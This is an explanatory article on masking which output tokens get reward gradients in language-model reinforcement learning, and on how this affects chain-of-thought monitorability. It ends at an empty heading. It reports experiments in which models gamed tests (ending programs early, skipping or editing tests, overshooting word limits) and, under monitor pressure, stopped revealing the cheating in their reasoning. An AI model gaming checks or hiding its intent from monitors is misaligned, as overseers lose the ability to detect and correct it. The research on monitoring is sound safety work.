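# Restricting which parts of a language model's output receive reward gradients

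## How reward reaches the tokens of an output

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a large language model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A current model's output has several parts. The model usually writes out its reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before it answers. It may also call tools such as a search engine, and some developers ask it for a report on its own conduct. Developers can choose which of these parts the reward affects. Some exclude a part because they hope that text never rewarded for looking good will remain reliable evidence about the model.

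### From a sampled token to an update

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A *span* is a marked stretch of the output, such as the reasoning, a tool call, the answer or a self-report. The marks are often part of the text itself. For example, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a search engine and prompted them to put their reasoning, queries and final answer between separate pairs of tags.

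When the output is complete, a program or model called the *grader* scores it to produce the reward. The grader can be a model trained to predict human preferences, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a few lines of code. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the result, the newest type of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on bulk text). *Search-R1* uses a very simple grader that extracts the text between the answer tags and checks whether it exactly matches the reference answer.

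The reward is one number for a whole transcript, and training must use it to adjust billions of weights. Policy-gradient methods do this, where "policy" means the model that acts. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, derives the gradient in a few lines. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the model's probability for each thing it did and the environment's probability for each thing it returned. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. This leaves the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's own actions (here, its tokens), multiplied by the reward. A small step in that direction makes the tokens of high-scoring transcripts more likely.

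The raw reward is a poor multiplier because a score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard question but low on an easy one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a sampled output scored than comparable samples. Its sign and magnitude set the direction and size of the update. OpenAI proves that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and a good baseline makes the update less noisy.

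One more factor completes the picture. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, a system for training tool-using agents, write the update with a mask. For a single reward their formula comes down to this:

g = Σₜ mₜ · A · ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

- t counts positions in the transcript, and Σₜ adds up the terms for all of them.
- yₜ is the token at position t.
- hₜ is the history before that token: the prompt, the model's earlier tokens, and anything a tool has returned.
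- π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, gives to that token after that history.
- ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It has one entry for every weight, and it points in the direction that raises the probability fastest.
- A is the advantage.
- mₜ is the entry for position t in the *gradient mask*, a list of zeros and ones. A 1 lets the reward act on that token's probability directly, and a 0 strikes the term out.
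- g is the direction in which the optimizer moves the weights, after averaging over many transcripts.

Working implementations add two restraints. Verma (2026) describes the usual one in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The software compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio has moved by about 20 per cent. The other restraint is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which engineers call the KL term after the Kullback-Leibler divergence it measures. This penalty matters for masking because it also acts on individual tokens.

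### Where the advantage comes from

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and still common algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), gets its baseline from other attempts at the same prompt. The software samples a group of outputs, say eight or sixteen, and scores each one. It then calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In Verma's example, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the reward on that prompt.

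GRPO then applies a transcript's single advantage to every token in it. *FIPO* (2026) points out that each token receives this credit regardless of what it contributed to the result. A detour in the middle of a correct solution gets the same +1 as the step that solved the problem. Their average credit differs only over many samples, because the detour also appears in failed solutions.

Supervised fine-tuning, which often comes before reinforcement learning, uses the same kind of mask. It trains the model to imitate example transcripts by raising the log-probability of each example token. In the formula, A is fixed at 1 and the text comes from a source other than the model. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) sets mₜ to 1 for the assistant's reasoning and tool calls and to 0 for the user's words and the tools' replies. The prompt is masked because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide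 to Agentic AI* (2026), training on it wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them.

Training software can also build the mask incorrectly. Verma reports that the conversation template of Qwen3.5, a family of language models, lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to locate the assistant's text. With the library's "assistant-only" option on, the run either stops with an error or continues with a mask of all zeros. In the second case, the loss curve can look plausible even though the model learns nothing.

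### Three choices in one transcript

Discussions of "training on the chain of thought" tend to conflate three decisions: what input the grader gets, which tokens the reward updates, and which weights change. To see how these differ, suppose a model is asked what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. In its reasoning, it writes that the year is probably 1932, that a guess might pass because the checker only compares years, but that a search takes little effort. It sends a query, the search engine returns a passage containing the date, and the model answers "1932". Jin and colleagues' scheme would treat the spans of this transcript as follows.

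| Span | Who wrote it | Does the grader read it? | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Model | No | 1 |
| Tool call | Model | No | 1 |
| Tool result | Search engine | No | 0 |
| Answer | Model | Yes | 1 |

This grader reads only "1932", so it is a *blind grader* with respect to the reasoning. The reasoning tokens still receive reward gradients because their mask is 1. If the answer scores above the group average, every token the model wrote becomes more likely, including the remark about guessing. Across many samples, remarks that don't affect the score become more likely about as often as they become less likely, while remarks that accompany better answers become more common. If the developer instead gives the whole transcript to a language-model grader that penalizes talk of fooling checkers, the reward depends on what the reasoning contains. This is *direct pressure*, and it can train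 a model to stop mentioning that it is guessing while it continues to guess.

**Which tokens the reward updates.** A developer can set the mask to 0 on the reasoning, so that the advantage multiplies only the terms for the tool call and the answer. The reward then doesn't act directly on the probability of the reasoning tokens. This choice is independent of what the grader reads. If the grader reads the whole transcript and lowers the score because of a remark in the reasoning, the update makes the tool call and the answer less likely but leaves out the term for the remark itself. A developer can also compute several rewards and apply each to its own span, as Du and colleagues do for reasoning and actions.

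Masking the reward and masking the KL penalty are separate decisions. If the mask covers only the reward part of the update, the penalty still pulls the tokens excluded from reward towards the reference model. This pull does not depend on the quality of the transcript's content, but it is still a form of training. Jin and colleagues apply their mask to both the reward term and the KL penalty.

The mask selects terms in a sum over tokens, but each remaining term has an entry for every weight in the network. In ordinary training, the same weights produce the reasoning, the query and the answer, so an update meant for "1932" also changes the weights that will produce the next chain of thought. Du and colleagues note that masking removes the direct attribution of reward but does not make reasoning and action independent, since they share parameters and each action depends on the reasoning before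 it. A change in one span caused by reward aimed at another is called *spillover*. Keeping the reward away from particular weights requires another method, such as using a separate model for each span.

### Why tool results carry a zero

Setting the mask to zero on the tool result is standard practice, and the reason is the derivation above, not safety. The passage came from the search engine, which does not depend on the model's weights, so the correct gradient contains no term for it. Without a mask, the software would compute the probability that the model would have written each word of the passage and multiply the gradient by the advantage, as if the model had generated those words. A good answer would then make the model more likely to recite the passage.

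*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, says that without the mask the model would learn to predict the rows the database returned, and so memorise particular contents. Verma warns that supervised fine-tuning without the mask teaches an agent to invent a tool's output instead of calling the tool and reading the reply. In either case, the masked text remains in the history hₜ, so the model can read it and act on it in later turns. The mask only stops the training from treating it as text the model wrote.

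The effect of omitting the mask varies widely between studies. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask and tested it on seven question-answering datasets. The average share of exactly correct answers was 43.1 per cent with the mask and 34.3 per cent without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the real search engine with a simulated one during training, ran the same comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller gap, 36.07 against 34.53, with no difference on two of its seven datasets. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which uses several tools, the reward collapsed to −1 soon after the mask was removed. The paper contrasts this collapse with earlier findings on single tools and suggests that feedback from many tools may make training less stable. Some variation is expected, because each result is a single comparison on a small model. The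 comparisons also measure only task performance and stability, so they give no evidence on whether a mask keeps any part of the output honest.

Masking the reasoning uses the same code as masking text the model didn't write, but it deliberately omits part of the correct gradient, because the model generated those tokens. Researchers sometimes mask tokens the model wrote to improve performance. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a method for training without labelled answers, masks the answer span and applies the reward only to the reasoning. According to *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), the common default is to give every token of the response a weight of 1, including both reasoning and action tokens. Reward therefore updates the chain of thought by default, even when no grader reads it.

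### Why leave a span free of pressure

Researchers usually judge a chain of thought's value as evidence by its *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought can leave out a great deal and still give a monitor what it needs. In the evaluations that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses, a separate monitor sees the reasoning and the context of the task, but not the answer, and predicts some property of the model's behaviour. One evaluation plants a hint in a science question, runs the question with and without the hint to establish its effect, and tests whether the monitor can find the hint's influence in the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for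 Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Reward may not be the cause, since that model can also do far more tasks without any written reasoning.

A model rewarded for good-looking answers learns to produce them whether or not it behaved well. Keeping reward off its reasoning may preserve evidence of how it behaved. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that when a model is trained only on outcomes, its reasoning is shaped solely through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. In the bridge example, "1932" looks the same to the grader whether the model searched or guessed, and only the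 reasoning shows which it did. Models that exploit flaws in their tests have often said so in their reasoning, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". Such statements can help monitors catch misbehaviour. The OpenAI/Hugging Face incident is perhaps the most serious publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without authorisation. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity, had it been running. Korbak and colleagues warn that even unpressured reasoning may be incomplete, because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down. They also leave open how much direct or indirect pressure a chain of thought can take before it stops being informative.

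## Hiding the reasoning from the grader

The most common restriction is a blind grader, which scores only the answer or, for an agent, only the actions and their result. Training still updates the model on its reasoning tokens, so the score influences how the model reasons.

### What happens to reasoning the grader doesn't read

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write the arrangement out. Given a question q, the model samples a chain of thought c, then an answer o that depends on both. The reward is a function r(q, o), in which c does not appear. The update nevertheless runs over the tokens of c and o together. With every mask entry for the model's own text set to 1, the formula from the previous section splits into two sums:

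g = A · Σ ∇ log π(tokens of c) + A · Σ ∇ log π(tokens of o)

The advantage A comes from the answer alone, but it multiplies both sums. To see what the first sum selects for, average over all the answers the model might give after a particular chain of thought:

average push on c = (V(c) − b) · ∇ log π(c | q)

V(c) = Σₒ π(o | c, q) · r(q, o)

- V(c) is the average reward of the answers that follow c, each weighted by its probability.
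- b is the baseline, the average reward for this question.
- ∇ log π(c | q) is the same gradient as before, summed over the whole chain of thought.

The wording of c therefore matters only through the answers it leads to. Suppose the model in the bridge example plans a search half of the time and guesses the other half. Searching gets the year right in 90 per cent of attempts and guessing in 60 per cent, so the baseline is 0.75. On average, chains of thought that plan a search get a weight of +0.15 in the gradient, and those that plan a guess get −0.15. Some of the chains that plan a guess also mention that the checker only compares years. If they lead to the same answers as those that don't mention it, both kinds average −0.15, so training makes guessing rarer without favouring the chains that leave out the checker's limitation.

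When the grader is flawed, training can favor reasoning that exploits the flaw. If a coding model can pass its tests by tampering with them, a chain of thought that plans the tampering may have an expected reward near 1, while an honest attempt at a hard problem has an expected reward of 0.3. Training then reinforces the plan, even though the grader never sees it. Hiding the reasoning therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking. The hope is only that the model will keep writing such plans down, since leaving them out wouldn't increase its reward.

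### OpenAI's experiments with a monitor

Much of the current policy goes back to March 2025, when *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reported two sets of experiments at OpenAI. The first took place while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, a relative of its o1 and o3-mini reasoning models. The model had to add features to code repositories so that all the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) passed. A second model, GPT-4o, which was prompted but not specially trained for the job, read the transcripts during training and flagged signs of cheating.

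During the run, the model found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. A text search could identify both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many cases the monitor had caught. They compared a monitor that saw the whole transcript with one that saw only the tool calls and final outputs.

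| | Monitor sees actions only | Monitor sees actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Caught: skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Caught: both tricks together | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags the text search confirmed | about 81% | about 77% |

Reading the chain of thought cut the missed cases from 40 to 5 per cent. The last row probably understates the performance of both monitors, because they checked for any kind of cheating and the text search covered only these two kinds. GPT-4o was also a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, which suggests that a developer can use an older, better-understood model to supervise a new one.

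The second set of experiments put the monitor's verdict into the reward. Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced reasoning model on similar tasks. This time they let it edit the tests, although they instructed it not to in the prompt. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. When the reward depended only on passing, cheating rose steadily. The monitor, which read only the reasoning in this experiment, caught almost all of it from about halfway through training. As the formula predicts, training reinforced plans to cheat along with the cheating itself, because those plans led to high scores.

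The researchers then applied direct pressure by changing the reward so that a solution had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The resulting model cheated less than the first one and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions from a model until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the pressured model gave more genuine solutions than the unpressured one, with no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, accepted cheating began to climb quickly in the pressured model but stayed low in the unpressured one. However, midway through training, the unpressured model often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

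A developer who could see the turning point could stop there. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they built tasks where software can detect the cheating, and most real tasks have no such check. They therefore suggest that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, meaning somewhat less capable models, or models that cost more to run, in exchange for reasoning that a monitor can still use.

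Baker and colleagues call it a tax because developers have good reasons to train the reasoning. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to generate, and penalizing bad plans improves behaviour for a while. A company that shows reasoning to its users also wants it to comply with its usage policies, but a separate model can write a summary for users so that the original reasoning doesn't have to be trained. They expect the cost savings and capability gains to be harder to replace.

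Their experiment is limited because editing a test takes little planning, and because the monitor didn't see the edits and seeing them would have made its job easier. Baker and colleagues think complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without open reasoning, although they expect this to become easier as models improve. The main result has held up in later work. Yan and Hewitt cite four other studies in which pressure from a monitor made models harder to monitor.

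Google DeepMind has since compared training runs with and without the model's thoughts hidden from the grader, in a passage of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small run that was not part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. One pair of small runs can't settle how large the effect is, but the comparison does isolate the effect of hiding the thoughts.

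### The case for leaving reasoning alone

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built a broader argument on this kind of finding in a position paper. They compare the chain of thought with a network's activations, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. Activations are worth studying partly because nobody rewards them for looking harmless. A chain of thought is largely free of that pressure too if the grader can't see it, and people can read it. By contrast, when an ordinary chat model writes out its reasoning on request, training has pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model says.

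There are two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. On hard tasks, the model has to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information from a late layer can return to an early one only through tokens the model has already written, so a long enough chain of serial thought must pass through the text. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down but tends to do so anyway. Korbak and colleagues regard this tendency as less robust than the need, since future models may face incentives that override it. A blind grader removes one such incentive, but it can do little about a change of architecture. Davies and Bearman mention press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed outright, that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" transformer that can do more of its reasoning internally.

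Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the co-authors, had been making the case since 2023. He expected that a model trained not to write bad thoughts would still think them in a less legible form. He argues that if the whole industry leaves reasoning alone, researchers will have months or years in which they can mostly tell what the best models are thinking, and can use that time to learn how training shapes a model's goals. He was less hopeful that companies would keep to the practice for long once a competitor found it profitable to stop.

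The case also rests on models being bad at hiding information without practice. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. That has partly changed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought substantially better than its predecessors do. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no better at this than Gemini 3.1 Pro after controlling for reasoning length. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was already unusually good at it, which nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out. A model that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to conceal anything, but some models could now alter their reasoning, even with a blind grader, if they had another motive to do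 so.

The strongest argument against a strict rule is the case for *process supervision*, which rewards the steps of the reasoning as well as the result. Before 2025, many safety researchers preferred it to rewarding results alone, because a model rewarded only for results can reach correct answers by bad reasoning or by cheating. The research organisation Ought called it "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues acknowledge this preference but argue that their results complicate the case for it, since including a monitor in the reward is a kind of process supervision, and in their experiment it made the reasoning less informative.

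Korbak and colleagues write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss in monitorability if process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. But it is hard to know that the loss is small, because in OpenAI's experiment the monitored reasoning looked best when it had stopped being useful. Some researchers want to reward reasoning for being informative instead of looking good, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this can improve monitorability.

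### When unread reasoning gives little away

A blind grader doesn't punish a model for mentioning what it is up to, but it doesn't reward the model for mentioning it either. Yan and Hewitt show how much can go missing. They built three tasks in which the reward contradicts the instructions:

- The prompt sets a word limit, and the reward goes to answers that exceed it.
- The prompt asks for a fair comparison of two responses that people liked equally, and the reward goes to judgements that favour the response from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
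- The prompt asks for correct code, and the reward goes to code that passes some of the tests but not all of them.

They trained three open-weight models on each task, along with control models whose reward matched the instructions. The reward always depended on the output alone. By the end of training, the models with the flawed rewards hacked in 87 per cent of cases on average, against 5 per cent for the controls. A monitor given the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. On the first task, some models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote three times the permitted length.

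Nobody had put any pressure on this reasoning to look innocent. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for, while the output drifts towards what the reward favours. If the answer will run long regardless, a paragraph about respecting the word limit has as high a V in the formula as a frank statement, so training does not push the model to replace one with the other.

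This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unpressured model, whose cheating the monitor caught almost every time. The kind of hack probably explains part of the difference. Tampering with a testing framework takes several deliberate steps, whereas a model can write too much, or favour one brand, without planning to. That can't be the full explanation, because monitorability was also poor on Yan and Hewitt's coding task, where no model averaged above 0.27 on their two measures (1 is perfect) and the results varied widely between runs. But that task requires less of a model than OpenAI's did, since a model can fail a test simply by leaving a bug in. Together, the studies suggest that a blind grader preserves much more evidence of hacks a model has to think through than of habits it can acquire without thinking.

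Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that still hides the reasoning from the grader. They collected outputs with high and low rewards from a training run and asked a language model to guess what the reward favored. They kept the guess that most improved an untrained model's score when added to its prompt, then trained the model with that description in the prompt. The model began to discuss the real reward in its reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method needs no prior knowledge of the flaw, but it works only if another model can describe the reward's pattern in words.

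### Training that shapes reasoning on purpose

A developer can hide the reasoning from the grader throughout reinforcement learning and still have shaped it heavily beforehand, mainly through supervised fine-tuning on written examples. When those examples contain reasoning, the training loss usually covers it, and this stage has no grader to hide it from. The model learns to reason in the style of the examples, including any habit of leaving things out.

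Baker and colleagues say fine-tuning could introduce less monitorable reasoning, which reinforcement learning would then strengthen. The formula shows why a grader that cannot see the reasoning would not correct this. If the fine-tuning examples teach a model to reason in polished, policy-compliant prose, and its answers score as well as before, the reward gives it no incentive to return to plainer reasoning. Baker and colleagues say the effect of such fine-tuning on monitorability is unclear. Davies and Bearman suggest that companies publish faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, which would reveal damage from any of these stages without disclosing the training recipe.

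A length penalty makes the reward depend on the reasoning, even if the program that applies it only counts tokens and doesn't interpret them. Korbak and colleagues list shortening the chain of thought as an example of direct supervision. The worry is that the model will do more of its thinking internally and write down less of what a monitor needs. OpenAI's researchers had not found this to be a problem by March 2025, but they were watching for it.

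People can also let the reasoning affect the reward again after the developer has removed it. If human raters see the chain of thought, or even a summary, their opinion of it may affect which answer they prefer. A reward model trained on those preferences will then carry the effect into later training, even if it reads only answers. Fixing bugs in training environments can have a similar result. During their main training run, Baker and colleagues used the monitor's flags to decide which environments to repair. This fixed hacks that the model described openly, but any it didn't describe could remain and keep earning reward. They had seen no evidence of this effect and considered the pressure on the reasoning very slight. Later sections cover spillover through shared weights, which is a separate route.

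### What developers have said about grading reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), published alongside the March 2025 study, recommends against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". It does not rule out light supervision but urges "extreme caution" with it, because developers will find it hard to tell when a model has begun to hide its intent. For users who want to see the reasoning, OpenAI proposes using a separate model to summarize or sanitize it. The post offers advice to developers in general and makes no commitment about how OpenAI will train its own models.

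The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set out the industry's joint position in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. The brief asks developers, all else equal, to "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" and, where appropriate, to avoid training the chain of thought for any purpose other than better outputs and actions. A blind grader fits this wording well because the reward can shape the reasoning only through what the reasoning leads to.

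The Frontier Model Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because publication would create pressure to sanitize it. Korbak and colleagues took no position on publication. Like them, the Forum makes an exception for process supervision, which it says may be the right approach even if it somewhat reduces monitorability. The recommendation is closer to a default than a commitment, because it is qualified by "all else equal" and allows this exception.

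Google DeepMind's safety team asks which pressures on the chain of thought are safe. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving, and take some credit for it. The summary also mentions a framework the team developed for working out when a company can optimize reasoning without making it much less legible. In September 2026, the DeepMind Institute, the company's outlet for essays on advanced AI, published an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan arguing for reasoning transparency. Davies and Bearman report that Shah and Dragan want closer scrutiny of training practices to make sure they don't encourage opaque reasoning.

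Anthropic helped found the Forum, and several of its researchers co-wrote the 2025 position paper, but the paper presents its authors' individual views, not their employers'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish measurements of their models' reasoning, including how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. These figures describe the finished model, not what the grader could read during training, so two companies with the same score may have followed different policies. Davies and Bearman's audit covers only these three companies and leaves out the Chinese developers.

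Outsiders can do little to check any of these positions. Davies and Bearman scored 21 things that companies could disclose about monitorability, each on five scales from 1 to 5. Optimization pressure on the chain of thought got the top mark for informativeness, because researchers have documented it better than any other cause of obfuscation, but it got the lowest mark for verifiability. The information is also commercially sensitive, so Davies and Bearman think companies are unlikely to volunteer it. A company may also break its own rule by accident, as some have.

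This makes it harder to get companies to accept the monitorability tax. A company that accepts it can't be sure that its competitors are doing the same, and Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure would provide some assurance. They are cautious about how much reputation can do. OpenAI drew much criticism when it reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, but it released the model anyway.

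## Masking the reasoning or the answer

Training with a grader that cannot see the reasoning can still reinforce any reasoning that leads to high scores. A stricter method sets the gradient mask to 0 on the reasoning and 1 on the answer. Developers can also reverse the mask and train only on the reasoning, for a different purpose. Both masks omit part of the correct gradient.

### What the update loses

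With the reasoning masked, only the answer's share of the update remains:

g = A · Σ ∇ log π(tokens of o)

To see what this trains, take the expected reward J, which is the average of V(c) over all the chains of thought the model might write for a question. Its full gradient is:

∇J = average over c of [ V(c) · ∇ log π(c | q) + ∇V(c) ]

- V(c) · ∇ log π(c | q) makes chains of thought that lead to high scores more likely.
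- ∇V(c) improves the answers that follow a given chain of thought, treating that chain as fixed text.

Masking the reasoning keeps ∇V(c) and deletes the reasoning term. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this changes the average update. The model learns to answer better after whatever reasoning it has written, but the reward doesn't directly train it to write more useful reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), which trains models on questions without an automatic checker, splits the gradient the same way, into one term for the reasoning trace and another for the answer tokens, and the reward scales both.

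In the bridge example, the full gradient moves the model towards planning a search, so its accuracy can rise from 75 per cent, when searches and guesses are equally common, towards the 90 per cent that searching achieves. Suppose instead that the mask covers the reasoning but not the tool call, and that updating one span does not affect the others. The model still plans to guess half of the time, but it can raise its score by learning to send a query even after writing that it will guess. Its accuracy would then reach 90 per cent, but half of its chains of thought would misdescribe what it did. Masking the reasoning can therefore make it a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

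Masking can remove the gradient entirely in some directions in weight space. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that start from a row of blanks and choose both which blank to fill and which token to put there. It constructs a two-token example in which changing the weights in a certain direction would raise the reward, but the gradient for the token choices alone has no component in that direction. Choosing positions and tokens is only analogous to producing reasoning and answers, but the algebra is similar.

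In a real network, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so masked reasoning still changes during training, as a later section explains. Experiments are needed to determine how it changes.

### Google DeepMind's masked and unmasked runs

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained the same model with and without a mask on its thinking. They mainly wanted to find out whether rewarding good moral arguments improves moral judgement. They cited earlier work and masked the thinking because they expected a reward aimed at the output to also put pressure on the chain of thought.

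They took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 candidates and translated the competing duties into logical formulas. A solver then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

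Gemma-4 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, wrote eight responses to each prompt. Each response had a block of thinking followed by a visible argument. The same model then graded the responses in a tournament, comparing all 28 pairs in both orders. A preference that flipped with the order counted as a tie. The software converted the results into a strength for each response and subtracted a length penalty to get its score. Each response's advantage was its score minus the mean score of the other seven.

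The mask applied only to the reward, and the KL penalty still covered the whole sequence. That penalty discourages changes to the model, so it probably doesn't explain the changes that followed.

| Change over training | Thinking masked | Thinking unmasked |
|---|---|---|
| Length of thinking | 392 to 265 words (−32%) | +47% |
| Length of answer | 780 to 1,078 words (+38%) | +17% |
| Word overlap between thinking and answer | −35% | +4% |

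The masked model's thinking fell from about a third of its output to a fifth, even though responses with longer thinking tended to score higher in both runs. Training on those scores made the unmasked model think longer, but the masked model's update left out the terms that would have reinforced longer thinking.

The answers grew longer despite the length penalty, which compares a response with the others in its group and so has no effect when all eight get longer together. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think the growth was a by-product of the style that the grader rewarded. Over training, the model's arguments became more like verdicts, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. With the thinking masked, the reward could act directly only on the visible answer. The unmasked model's style changed in the same way but only about 71 per cent as strongly, perhaps because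 its updates were spread over more tokens.

The researchers then tested the models on moral questions unlike the training dilemmas.

| Measure | Before training | Masked | Unmasked, compared with masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (lower is better) | 14.3% | 6.6% | +0.7 points, within the margin of error |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem (lower is better) | 5.2% | 7.5% | +5.8 points |
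| Sides with the narrator, whoever tells the story (lower is better) | 45.3% | 44.0% | +3.7 points |
| Picks the right moral for a fable (higher is better) | 56.5% | 53.4% | +2.1 points |

Both models became much more consistent without getting better at judging. Masking slightly reduced accuracy on the fables but made the model less likely to accept a user's framing. Rescoring the framing results with a larger Gemma model showed a similar gap. It is less clear that the mask caused the difference in siding with the narrator, because a third run that kept the mask but used computer-generated dilemmas was 4.6 points worse on that measure than the main masked run.

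The change in reasoning length also depended on the task. On posts asking for everyday advice, the masked model's reasoning averaged 343 words and the unmasked model's averaged 462. On the fables, the masked model's reasoning was slightly longer, at 401 words against 388.

The 35 per cent fall in overlap is the most worrying result for monitoring. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that masking may separate a model's stated justification from its verdict, as we would expect from the bridge example. But they add that shared vocabulary is not the same as faithfulness. A model can repeat its reasoning in the answer without having relied on it, or rely on its reasoning and word the answer differently. Some of the fall could also come from the change in lengths. The study didn't test whether masking made the model's thinking more or less informative to a monitor, so it doesn't show whether the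 mask served its safety purpose.

The comparison is also limited to one model size and one run per configuration, so its margins of error reflect variation between test questions but not between training runs. Besides the mask, the runs differed in their length penalty, which counted thinking tokens only in the unmasked run. Penalizing thinking should have shortened it, so the penalty can't easily explain the 47 per cent growth, but a cleaner experiment would have used the same penalty in every run.

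Answers that lengthen under training may also come to include some of the reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied this in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a thinking block. They switched thinking off by inserting an empty block and trained the models on maths. The reward acts only on the visible answer, as it does when reasoning is masked, although here the model writes no separate reasoning to mask. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common.

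Zhu and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing thinking mode. They identified a small set of directions in its activations that separate thinking from not thinking. When they reset those directions to their values from before training, 75 per cent of the improvement disappeared. If reasoning moves into the answer in this way, people can still read it, but the grader now scores the text it appears in. Less of the reasoning could then take place in the thinking, which a developer masks to keep it free of pressure. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reported longer answers, which are consistent with such a shift, but they didn't test for it.

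### Fine-tuning on the answer alone

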